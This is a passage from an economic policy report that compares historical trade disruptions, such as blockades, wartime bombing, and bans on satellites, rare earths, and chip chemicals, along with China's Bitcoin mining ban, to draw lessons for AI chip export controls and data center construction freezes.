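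Davis and Irwin conclude that the disruptions did not speed up American industrialization, although they may have moved resources from one group of industries to the other. In the published version, *Trade disruptions and early US industrialization* (2026), they say only that this shift may have happened "at least temporarily." Even this smaller claim needs some caution, because military orders probably account for part of the wartime boom in their infant industries, which include navy ships, firearms and army boots.

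Congress also passed a new tariff in 1816, which makes it hard to say what kept the surviving mills open. *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England* (Rosenbloom 2002) argues that the disruption itself led to the tariff. Manufacturers who had invested while British goods were absent lobbied Congress for protection, and they won increasingly strong protection through 1828. If so, the embargo and war had a lasting effect because they created a group of owners with political influence, whether or not the mills could compete on price. A chip industry that grew up under an export ban could likewise lobby its government to keep American chips out after the ban ended.

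*The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom 2025) still lists the embargo among the historical accidents that helped American industry develop. This is compatible with Davis and Irwin's totals, because the disruptions could have helped cotton mills and hurt shipyards, changing the mix of industries without increasing industry overall.

### Places that lost their lead

It also matters whether a country that freezes its own construction regains its position afterward. Evidence from Germany's airports and Japan's cities supports opposite conclusions.

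In 1937, Berlin had 30.8% of Germany's air passengers and Frankfurt had 9.5%. The division of Germany after the Second World War left West Berlin surrounded by East German territory. Frankfurt had overtaken Berlin by 1960, and by 1988 Frankfurt had 36.5% of West German traffic and Berlin had 8.4%. The hub stayed in Frankfurt after Germany reunified in 1990. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) examined passenger records from ten German airports between 1927 and 2002 and found that division had a large effect on the two cities' shares and reunification had no detectable effect.

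Their explanation is the sunk cost of building a hub. Let *B* be the present value of the profits from a hub in Berlin, *F* the same for Frankfurt, and *H* the cost of creating a new hub. The hub moves from Berlin to Frankfurt only if *F* − *B* is greater than *H*, and moves back only if *B* − *F* is greater than *H*. Division lowered *B* enough to meet the first condition. Reunification raised *B* again, but not enough to meet the second, so the hub stayed in Frankfurt.

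In a plausibility check, Redding and colleagues estimated that moving Germany's air hub from Frankfurt to another large German city would change total passenger numbers only modestly. A change of 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion in present value, if airports earn €10 per passenger and the discount rate is 3%. Berlin's planned new terminal was expected to cost more than twice that, about €2 billion, and would have had at most a third of the capacity needed to replace Frankfurt.

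The evidence is against Frankfurt having become the better location for some other reason. In 2002, about 5.1 million of Berlin's departing passengers came from within 50 kilometers of the airport, compared with 4.6 million of Frankfurt's. Frankfurt led because about half of its departing passengers were changing planes. In each of 15 other European countries, the largest airport in 1937 was still the largest in 2002, so hubs were not moving in general either.

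Frankfurt's advantage over other West German cities seems to have begun with a military decision. Before the war, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne had about as much air traffic as Frankfurt. In 1948, the US military chose Frankfurt as its European air terminal, and the airport gained a second runway during the Berlin airlift. A similar early decision could also determine which country gains from a construction freeze elsewhere. However, Germany remained divided for more than 40 years, and in polls from the 1980s fewer than 10% of West Germans expected reunification in their lifetime. Airlines and airports could therefore invest in Frankfurt as if the division were permanent, whereas few investors would treat a one-year freeze that way.

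The bombing of Japan was far more destructive but much shorter. American bombers attacked 66 cities, killed about 300,000 people and destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities. The heaviest attacks came in the last five months of the war. Davis and Weinstein followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities, about 80% of which had seen almost no bombing, to find out whether the damaged cities regained their relative size.

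If the losses were permanent, a city's wartime decline would not predict its later growth. If they were temporary, the hardest-hit cities would grow faster than others until they caught up. To isolate the effect of bombing, Davis and Weinstein used only the part of each city's population change that could be predicted from deaths and destroyed buildings. They found that the typical city had fully regained its relative size by 1960. After they adjusted for growth before the war, recovery was about three-quarters complete in 1960 and complete by 1965.

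Government aid did little to cause this. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees can't be the whole explanation either, since the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's people and the city still returned to its earlier growth path. Redding and colleagues report that a follow-up study, Davis and Weinstein (2004), *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, found that particular industries came back as well as population.

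Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery mainly to lasting geographic advantages, such as access to the sea, rivers and flat land. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, give more weight to clustering and expectations. They studied city blocks within Hiroshima, where the bomb destroyed the center and spared many buildings on the outskirts. The center was again the main place of business within five years, and features such as altitude and access to water did not explain its recovery.

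In Takeda and Yamagishi's model, people and firms gain from being near one another, so returning to the center makes sense if others will return too. When they removed those gains, the model no longer predicted a recovery. With the gains included, it had two possible outcomes, and the center recovered in only one of them. They suggest that people expected the center to recover, perhaps because of government plans, existing property rights and the surviving tram network, and that this expectation helped make it happen. Such expectations would also explain why studies of wartime bombing usually find that the effects fade, while studies of other large shocks often find that they last. The evidence for expectations is indirect, because it comes from the model, not from records of what residents believed.

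If this is right, the United States would be more likely to regain data center investment after a freeze that companies had always expected to end. Bombing is an imperfect comparison, though, because a construction freeze leaves existing data centers running and gives companies time to plan sites elsewhere. Japan's undamaged cities had no such time to prepare.

### Inventing around a shortage

French spinners gained from the blockade because it kept out a competing product. A chip ban also shields foreign chipmakers from competition, but it deprives foreign AI developers of chips they need. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, studied how British cotton mills responded to a similar loss.

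In 1860, Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the American Civil War began in 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and British textile output fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was lower in quality and harder to clean and prepare for spinning.

Hanlon counted British patents for the three kinds of machine that mattered most for using Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibers; and carding machines, which clean them further. These patents rose sharply compared with those for other spinning technology, peaked three years into the war, and stayed high for one to two years after it ended. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that the waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30%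 between 1862 and 1868.

The inventions seem to have had a large effect, judging by cotton prices. Indian cotton had become much more plentiful relative to American cotton, which would normally lower its relative price. That relative price did fall at first, reaching its lowest point in early 1862, but it then recovered and stayed at or above its prewar level through 1874 because better machines had made Indian cotton more useful to the mills. In contrast, the relative prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, stayed low. Britain bought so little of either that inventors had little reason to design machines for them.

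In the theory that Hanlon tested, whether a shortage should have this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between two inputs. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of one input reduces its relative use by 2%. Invention shifts toward the input that has become relatively more plentiful if the elasticity is above 1, and the shift is strong enough to raise that input's relative price in the long run if the elasticity is above 2. An earlier estimate for Indian and American cotton was 1.96, while Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5 but imprecise. A shortage is therefore more likely to redirect invention when a fairly close substitute exists.

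Britain was unusually well placed to respond to the cotton shortage. It had a large and innovative textile machinery industry, and textile inventions made up more than 11% of British patents between 1855 and 1883. Its mills could also buy as much Indian cotton as India could supply. Chinese AI developers have a similar reason to adapt their software to weaker domestic chips, but controls on chipmaking tools limit how many of those chips they can get. Hanlon's results are good evidence that a shortage can redirect research and that the resulting methods can remain in use after the shortage ends. They don't show that the shortage left British cotton mills better off than they would have been without it.

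### Why some effects lasted

The table compares the five cases. Only Germany and Japan come close to a full return to earlier conditions, and they had opposite outcomes.

| Disruption | Length | Later outcome | Did earlier conditions return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of British goods in France | 1806–1813, after lesser disruption from 1803 | Protected regions had more cotton spinning until at least 1887 | No, tariffs followed |
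| Embargo and war in the United States | 15 months, then 1811–1814 | Infant industries kept part of their gains | Partly, since imports returned but Congress raised tariffs |
| Division of Germany | More than 40 years | The air hub stayed in Frankfurt | Mostly |
| Bombing of Japanese cities | Mainly five months | Cities regained their relative size within 20 years | Yes |
| Cotton shortage in Britain | 1861–1865 | Indian cotton kept its higher relative price through 1874 | Partly, since the blockade ended but Indian cotton remained relatively plentiful |

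The American case offers the best comparison of short and long disruptions, because the same industries went through a short one and then a longer one. They expanded much more during the longer disruption, but length may not be the only reason, because that disruption was also more severe. The tonnage of ships entering American ports fell by 50% in 1808 and by nearly 90% between 1811 and 1814.

Sunk costs explain why the air hub stayed in Frankfurt, but little about French cotton spinning, where the machines were cheap and wore out quickly. Cotton spinning seems to have lasted because local firms and workers built up experience. Clustering can also undo the effects of a disruption, as it may have done in Hiroshima.

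France and the United States both imposed tariffs after the disruption, so neither case shows how many of the new mills would have survived open competition with Britain. The closest evidence is the 22% fall in American infant industries in 1815 and 1816. China's government could also protect its chipmakers if American chips returned.

**Distance from the technology frontier.** French spinners were in a position much like that of Chinese chipmakers now. The blockade gave them customers by keeping out British yarn, while British law denied them machines and skilled workers. They expanded anyway, because French mechanics could already build the machines and most mills probably still ran them by hand. Advanced chipmaking is much harder to copy because it depends on specialized tools from suppliers in several countries. Juhász warns that protection can be "an extremely blunt tool" where the underlying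 conditions for an industry are missing.

Juhász also urged caution about applying the cotton results today. In an interview for Smith (2018), *Testing the infant-industry argument*, Juhász said that the infant-industry argument works only for countries behind the technology frontier. Juhász added that multinational companies now move technology and people across borders much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without a long period of protection. Export controls restrict some of those movements, which makes a controlled industry more like French cotton spinning but also limits the faster way to catch up.

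### Regional gains and national totals

A comparison between regions measures how one changed relative to another, which can differ from the effect on the whole country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blockade adds 30 units of capacity in the north of a country and leaves the south unchanged. The north gains 30 units relative to the south, and the country also gains 30. If the north instead gains 10 and the south loses 20 because customers and workers move north, the relative gain is still 30, but the country loses 10.

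Some of this may have happened in France. Cotton spinning nearly disappeared from the southern departments during the nineteenth century, perhaps partly because of competition from northern mills. National capacity still grew from about 1 million spindles in 1812, counting only the territory France kept after the wars, to almost 5 million in 1887. The regional comparison can't show how much of that growth the blockade caused.

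A study of data centers that moved abroad during a freeze would have the same problem. Canada might gain many more than France, but researchers could not tell from that difference how much compute other countries had gained in total, or how much the world had lost.

Davis and Irwin avoid this problem by measuring national output, but they have no unaffected United States to compare it with. They estimate *N* by extending earlier trends, so they may attribute to the lost imports a change caused by something else, such as new technology or shifting demand. In regional studies, neighboring places tend to resemble one another, so 88 departments provide less independent evidence than 88 unrelated places would. Davis and Irwin note that some location-based studies may overstate their results for this reason. Juhász's margins of error allow for this similarity.

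Researchers also prefer cases where the government did not choose which industry to help, because this makes cause and effect easier to separate. French cotton spinning grew without much support from Napoleon, and the British government left the mills to deal with the cotton shortage themselves. These cases therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a government responds to a restriction with large subsidies and guaranteed orders, as China's has done for chips. Such a government could build more capacity than these cases suggest.

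## Modern export bans: satellites, rare earths, chip materials and the firms affected

Export bans on advanced goods resemble today's chip controls more closely than Napoleon's blockade does. The goods are hard to make, a few suppliers dominate the market, and the targeted governments can pay for substitutes. The United States restricted exports of satellites, China restricted rare earths, and Japan restricted chemicals for chipmaking, and all three later eased their limits.

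### American satellites

The United States regulated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the period from 1976 to 2014, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020) traces how the rules changed. In 1996, the government moved satellites to the looser rules for civilian goods with military uses. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, then came under investigation for allegedly helping China work out why Chinese rockets carrying American satellites had failed. Officials feared that the advice had also helped China's missile program. In 1998, Congress returned satellites to ITAR, where they stayed until November 2014.

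The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. It was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. The fall was steeper by other measures. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, reported that American manufacturers won 75% of contracts for large commercial satellites between 1995 and 1999, but 38% of satellite contracts in the first seven months of 2000. AIA's *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, a press release from the American aerospace industry's trade association, reported a fall from 73% to 27%. Manufacturers record revenue when a satellite launches, often three years or more after the order, so any effect of the 2014 reform would have appeared in revenue only from about 2017.

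ITAR covered parts as well as whole satellites, which gave European manufacturers a reason to stop using American components. Alcatel Space, a French company, began to market "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. A source in Time's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry* says European governments encouraged the change that year for security and commercial reasons. Operators such as Eutelsat could then launch on Chinese rockets for less than the $80 million to $100 million that launches cost elsewhere. According to The Space Review, an online magazine, Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at the parts maker Com Dev said the company had also reduced its dependence on American suppliers because the license delays were unacceptable.

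Analysts disagree about how much of the American loss the rules caused. A 2007 survey of 202 respondents, led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, put lost foreign sales at $2.35 billion between 2003 and 2006, or 17% of the industry's foreign sales but about 1% of its total revenue. The Space Review, relying partly on talks with satellite executives, estimated losses of $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999. Both figures depend on companies' own accounts of why they lost business, and companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame the rules.

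Hoffner puts more weight on the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, which bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar and led Teledesic to cancel a large satellite order. Europe and China were also developing navigation satellites by then and had their own reasons to build a space industry. Hoffner adds that much of the revenue from 1996–1998 came from satellites that customers had ordered earlier, when ITAR also applied.

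That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the earlier rules were less strict in practice. Washington granted waivers for Chinese launches, and Chinese rockets launched nine ITAR-controlled satellites before 1996. The drop in contracts in early 2000 also came before the 2001 recession, although seven months of contracts is a small sample. Hoffner's best evidence is the recovery. In Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), analysts and executives doubted that American manufacturers would regain their old position even if Congress changed the law. Two years later, with the law still in force, the American share of revenue was higher than before 1999. Hoffner concedes that it might have been even higher without ITAR, but the rules had not driven customers away permanently.

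By 2013, Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had scrapped its whole line of ITAR-free satellites. The State Department had found that the company's most profitable ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been free of controlled American parts, because several American suppliers had shipped components without the required licenses. The 2014 reform of the export rules can't explain the line's disappearance. It came later, and satellites with American parts still could not go to China after it, so the main reason to buy an ITAR-free satellite remained.

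European companies kept making satellites, but they were not as independent of American parts as they advertised. Analysts could similarly overestimate China's independence in AI chips. CSIS reports that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making 2 million chiplets (pieces of a larger chip) for its Ascend processors. Counting those processors as Chinese production would overstate what Chinese factories could do.

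### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, usually in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, lights and electronics. Most are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China accounted for 27% of world output in 1990 and 98% of world mine production in 2009, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). In July 2010, China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision in disputed waters, and reports soon followed that China had stopped rare earth shipments in retaliation. Prices rose 10-fold for some of the metals and 45-fold for others, then began to fall in late 2011. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization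 and won in 2014. China dropped the quotas in 2015.

New supply came slowly, and part of it failed. Mountain Pass in California was the world's main source of rare earths before the mid-1980s but later closed. Molycorp bought the mine in 2009 and reopened it, then went bankrupt in 2015, when prices were far below their peak. MP Materials, which had a Chinese rare earth company as a minority shareholder, restarted the mine in 2018. Lynas, an Australian company, ran the other large project. It began processing rare earths in Malaysia in 2013 and survived the fall in prices. Alfaro and colleagues note that the new mines ran below their planned capacity.

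Both projects predate the Chinese restrictions. Malaysia approved the Lynas plant in 2007, and Molycorp bought Mountain Pass a year before the quota cut, so at least some of their output belongs in *N*, the capacity that would have existed anyway. Mountain Pass still shows how sunk costs can preserve capacity. Molycorp's investors lost money, but another company could still reopen the site.

China now mines about 60% of the world's rare earths and still does about 90% of the processing. Other countries have gained more in mining than in processing, and in 2025, fifteen years after the first restrictions, buyers abroad still depended on China for processing. That April, China restricted exports of six rare earths and of rare earth magnets, and in October it announced controls that applied to every country. IFP (2025), an American think tank, called the potential impact extraordinary.

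Manufacturers that used rare earths responded more strongly than miners did. Alfaro and colleagues compared industries from 2002 to 2018 by their exposure, meaning how heavily they relied on rare earths that had no good substitutes. They used a language model to identify patents for technologies that replaced rare earths or used them more efficiently. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents after the restrictions, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Exposed industries in China showed no clear gain in either. One of the patents came from Daesung Electric, a Korean company that redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare earth magnet, citing the price increase.

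The surge in patents ended after 2015, once China had lifted its quotas. The effect may still have lasted, because a company that has redesigned a product to work without a rare earth magnet has no need to put the magnet back. Alfaro and colleagues infer from the strength of the response that manufacturers expected the restrictions to last or return. If so, the case fits the theory that investment depends on how long people expect a restriction to last.

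Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade to estimate what the innovation was worth. In the model, when technology was held fixed, the restrictions shifted production of rare earth-intensive goods toward China and did considerable economic damage elsewhere. When companies could innovate, other countries avoided almost all of that damage. Some of their industries grew, but the countries as a whole ended up roughly where they would have been without the restrictions.

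During the British cotton shortage, inventors worked on machines for Indian cotton, a substitute. Rare earths have few substitutes, so inventors found ways to use less of them. Chinese AI developers can do both, by adapting their software to domestic chips or getting more from each foreign chip they have. They are less able to avoid the shortage altogether than an engineer who can design a sensor without a magnet, because training a large AI model always takes a great deal of compute.

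### Japanese chip chemicals

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate license for each contract to export three chemicals to South Korea. They were photoresist, used to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers; hydrogen fluoride, used to etch and clean the wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, used in chips and screens. Japan said South Korea was failing to prevent the resale of sensitive goods. The two countries were also disputing compensation for forced labor during the Second World War.

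This was a licensing requirement, and Japan soon began to approve exports. Haggard and Kim, in a 2020 analysis for the Korea Economic Institute of America, report that shipments of photoresist resumed in August, fluorinated polyimide in September, and liquid hydrogen fluoride in mid-November. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 88%, while exports of the other two chemicals did not fall much.

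In 2018, South Korea bought 88% of its imported photoresist from Japan, but only 32% of its imported hydrogen fluoride. The large drop was therefore in hydrogen fluoride, which Korean companies could already get from other suppliers, mainly in China. South Korea was far more vulnerable on photoresist, but Japan kept approving exports of it.

South Korea responded by funding its materials industry and finding new suppliers. The government raised its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020. It also offered 2.5 trillion won in loans to help Korean companies invest in foreign companies with the technology they needed. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, succeeded in making extremely pure hydrogen fluoride. The American company DuPont announced a $28 million photoresist plant in South Korea. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea bought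 more from Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and that production in South Korea rose at both Korean companies and the local subsidiaries of Japanese ones. Japanese companies therefore owned some of the new capacity.

Japanese producers as a group lost little. Their hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 95%, and Japan's output of chip-related products did not fall. Investors had expected worse, and shares in two Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers, Morita and Stella Chemifa, fell by 20% and 16% in the first six weeks.

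Hydrogen fluoride sales did not recover when Japan resumed approvals. The Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* reports that South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan were $680,000 in June 2020, down 87% from a year earlier. Makioka and Zhang's data show that these imports were still low in May 2021. An interruption of about four months changed what Korean companies bought for at least another 18 months. Licensing may explain part of this, because every contract still needed its own approval and Japan could refuse at any time.

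Japan removed the special requirements in 2023, when its relations with South Korea improved. Makioka and Zhang's data end about two years earlier, so they cannot show whether Korean buyers went back to their old suppliers. The data do fit the idea that buyers pay for a second supplier after a supply scare. South Korea also had advantages that few countries would have in AI chips. It needed to replace only one chemical, it could already import that chemical from elsewhere, and it had Samsung and SK Hynix as customers for any local producer that succeeded.

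### What controls did to the companies

It is hard to separate a ban's effects on a whole country from the effects of other events at the time, so economists have compared companies that lost customers or suppliers with similar companies that did not.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the US Commerce Department's lists of restricted foreign organizations. The main one is the Entity List. American companies need a license to sell certain goods to an organization on it, and the department usually refuses. When the department lists a Chinese company, only that company's American suppliers lose a customer. The paper compares those suppliers with similar-sized American companies in the same industry that also exported to China, for three years before and after the listing. It also compares listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones.

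*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian products with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a public consultation. The paper compares companies in China that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported the dropped ones.

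CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It used their earnings calls to identify those affected by the 2019 Huawei listing or the October 2022 controls, then compared research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after.

| | American suppliers | Listed Chinese buyers | Chinese importers | Chip companies |
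|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Crosignani and colleagues | Crosignani and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | CSIS |
| Sample | 655 exporters to China, 126 of them affected, 2007–2022 | Chinese companies on US control lists | 10,382 importers, 2000–2013 | 30 American and allied companies |
| Comparison group | Similar exporters with no listed customer | Unlisted Chinese companies | Importers of the 18 dropped products | Companies that reported no impact |
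| Trade ties | 50–75% more breaks with unlisted Chinese customers; 60–68% fewer new Chinese customers | More Chinese suppliers, fewer American ones, about the same total | Imports of restricted goods down 89.5% from the US and 55.4% from all countries | Not studied |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% | Not reported | Down 3.4% | Not studied |
| Research spending | Not reported | Not reported | Up 49.1% | After 2019: up about 30% in both groups. After 2022: up 68%, against 27% in the comparison group |
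| Patent applications | Not reported | Not reported | Up 41.3% | After 2019: up 21%, against 12% in the comparison group |

American suppliers lost more business than the law required because they also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any export-control list. They may have feared that these customers would resell the goods or end up on a list themselves. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. They cut employment by 6.6%, and their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% in the 20 days after a listing, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their capital spending did not clearly fall, so they seem to have expected the damage to be limited.

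CSIS found no sign that the controls reduced research at chip companies, but its result for 2022 is hard to interpret. The affected companies sold AI chips and the tools to make them, and demand for both soared after 2022. Their research spending might have grown even faster with full access to China. CSIS names the AI boom, government subsidies and the companies' large profits as likely explanations. The 2019 comparison is easier to interpret, since research spending grew equally in both groups. But it still rests on simple averages of a few companies chosen from a stock index's 2024 members, which leaves out any that had dropped off the index by then.

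Companies could lose revenue without cutting research, so both sets of results may be right. A longer or wider ban might lead them to cut research too. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models how losing some or all sales to China would affect American chip companies' revenue, research and jobs. The model assumes a loss of sales, so it projects possible damage and does not test whether the existing controls have caused any.

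Chinese companies placed on U.S. export-control lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones quickly enough to keep their total number of suppliers about the same. They also seem to have bought more from other countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American companies that supplied the listed buyers earned more revenue after the listings, especially those in countries allied with the United States. ASML, for example, sold more lithography machines to Chinese companies for several years before the Dutch government restricted those sales. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the study's authors, argues that controls should be judged by whether they protect American companies' competitive position, which means blocking foreign sellers as well. On that view, the sales that moved to ASML resulted from a preventable flaw in how Washington designed the controls.

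In Liu and colleagues' study, Chinese importers could not replace most of what they had lost, and they began to do more research and file more patents. The increase in patents covered many technologies besides the restricted ones, came mainly from private companies and continued for at least six years. It remained when Liu and colleagues counted only patents that the Chinese authorities later granted, which should exclude most copies of foreign inventions. The evidence on research spending is weaker. When the researchers matched each affected company to a closely similar one, the increase in patents remained but the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant.

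Officials dropped products from the rule partly because other countries also sold them, so the comparison firms, which imported those products, may have faced different conditions from the start. This problem is less serious because Liu and colleagues adjusted for earlier growth, research and patenting, and because the two groups' patenting had followed similar paths before 2007.

Research on Russia shows how much the government's response matters. Liu and colleagues cite two studies, neither of which measured innovation. Nigmatulina (2021) found that sanctioned Russian companies did better after 2014 because the state subsidized them. Egorov and colleagues (2025) found that export bans harmed Russian companies after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

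### Why patents and suppliers are not the same as capacity

The importers in Liu and colleagues' study became more inventive but slightly smaller. Their sales fell 3.4% and their capital, including plant and equipment, fell 5.7% compared with similar companies. A company that does research to make up for a missing part may be no better off than if it had kept buying the part. The research could still raise sales or profits later, but Liu and colleagues found no such gains by 2013.

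Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their patent applications in those technologies by 361%, but this was only 0.07 more applications per supplier per year, or about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. They also had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that had failed by then were missing, and some of those in the records may have won their customers because they had already developed something useful.

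Counting suppliers doesn't measure their quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker has 20 suppliers and replaces two American toolmakers with two Chinese ones. It still has 20 suppliers, so Crosignani and colleagues' data would record a full replacement. But if 80 of every 100 chips made with the old tools worked and only 50 of every 100 made with the new ones do, the factory gets 37.5% fewer working chips from the same number of wafers. Its cost per working chip rises by 60%, and it could lose its customers as soon as foreign chips returned.

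CSIS reports that China produces twice as many papers on chip design and production as the United States. Some of that research may lead to better chips, but a laboratory result has to work reliably on millions of chips before it adds to a country's supply.

Comparisons between companies, like those between French regions, can also show a gain when the country as a whole had none, for example if restricted companies hired engineers away from unrestricted ones. Estimating *N* for the whole country is difficult because Chinese industries have also grown quickly without foreign bans. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China became a leading producer of solar panels and electric vehicles without pressure from export controls.

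These studies also don't show what happens after a restriction ends. Liu and colleagues' data stop in 2013, when the 2007 rule was still in force, and leave open whether the extra research lasted or raised productivity. Crosignani and colleagues followed companies for three years after a listing. The stronger test is whether customers keep buying from the new producers once the old suppliers can sell again. ITAR-free satellites never reached that point, and Korean hydrogen fluoride reached it only in 2023.

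## Computing that moved: a mining ban and data center freezes

A new chip industry takes many years to build, but owners can ship existing computers across a border in weeks. In June 2021, China's government banned Bitcoin mining, and miners in what was then the world's largest mining industry shut down, moved abroad or continued in secret. Freezes on data center construction, like those in Singapore, Dublin and New York, work more slowly because they redirect only new projects.

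### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run chips that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Whoever finds a valid answer adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Mining chips can't run AI models, but mining, like AI, needs expensive hardware and a lot of electricity.

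The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, estimated each country's share of the global hashrate every month from September 2019 to January 2022. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives more recent estimates from Luxor, which sells services to miners. The table's first four dates use Cambridge's figures, and the last two use Luxor's.

| Share of global hashrate (%) | Sept. 2019 | April 2021 | Aug. 2021 | Jan. 2022 | Late 2025 | June 2026 |
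|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5 | 46 | 0 | 21.1 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| United States | 4.1 | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4 | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 | – | about 1.6 |
| Russia | – | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 17.2 |

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. By late December it was almost back to its level before the ban, and in February it reached a new record, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). American capacity rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Kazakhstan's peaked at 27 EH/s in October. New machines account for some of this growth, but the speed of the recovery suggests that many machines came from China.

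Chinese miners were already used to moving. Every year they took their machines from Xinjiang, where power came mainly from coal, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower during the rainy season. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the 2020 season (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*).

China was also losing its lead before the ban. Its share fell by 29.5 percentage points in the 19 months to April 2021, while the American share rose by 12.7 points. If both trends had continued in a straight line, China would have had about 32% of the global hashrate in January 2022, and the United States about 23%. The reported shares were 21% and 38%. With these trends as the counterfactual *N*, the ban reduced China's share by about 11 points, and the United States gained about 15. The American gain is larger partly because Russia and Iran also lost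 share, so the ban probably does not explain all of it. This counterfactual does not work for much later dates, because China's share would have reached zero in late 2023.

### How much mining stayed in China

Cambridge's data show no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Miners could not have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge's researchers think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped. They probably used virtual private networks (VPNs) to appear to be outside China in July and August, then became less afraid of showing their location.

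In The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*, the head of the Cambridge project said it was unclear how many miners had really unplugged their machines. Many must have, because the global hashrate fell. Analysts calculate the hashrate from how quickly the whole network solves its puzzles, so disguising a machine's location with a VPN wouldn't lower it.

Covert mining has continued ever since. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) describes an industry that moved off the grid but never entirely left. Luxor estimates China's hashrate at 145 EH/s in late 2025 and 115 EH/s in June 2026. Police raids in Xinjiang in December 2025 contributed to the decline, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog.

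These estimates imply that China has more mining power under the ban than it had before. The global hashrate was a little over 190 EH/s before the crackdown, so China's 46% share came to roughly 90 EH/s. But mining machines have become much more efficient since then, and China's share is now about a quarter of its April 2021 level. The ban therefore greatly reduced China's position in the industry without ending mining there.

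### Problems with the mining index

Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its members' computing power and divides the rewards. Pools can see their members' internet addresses, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used these addresses to estimate where mining took place. Its *Methodology* explains that only three or four pools supplied data at any time. They covered between 32% and 38% of the global hashrate, and most were once headquartered in China, so early versions of its map probably overstated China's share.

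VPNs caused the largest errors just after the ban. Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9% of the global hashrate in August 2021, although Cambridge knew of little or no mining in either country. Some of the Chinese miners who disappeared from the data that summer must have been counted in other countries, so the August figures for the United States and Kazakhstan may be too high. The January 2022 figures are more reliable because miners in China were hiding their location less by then.

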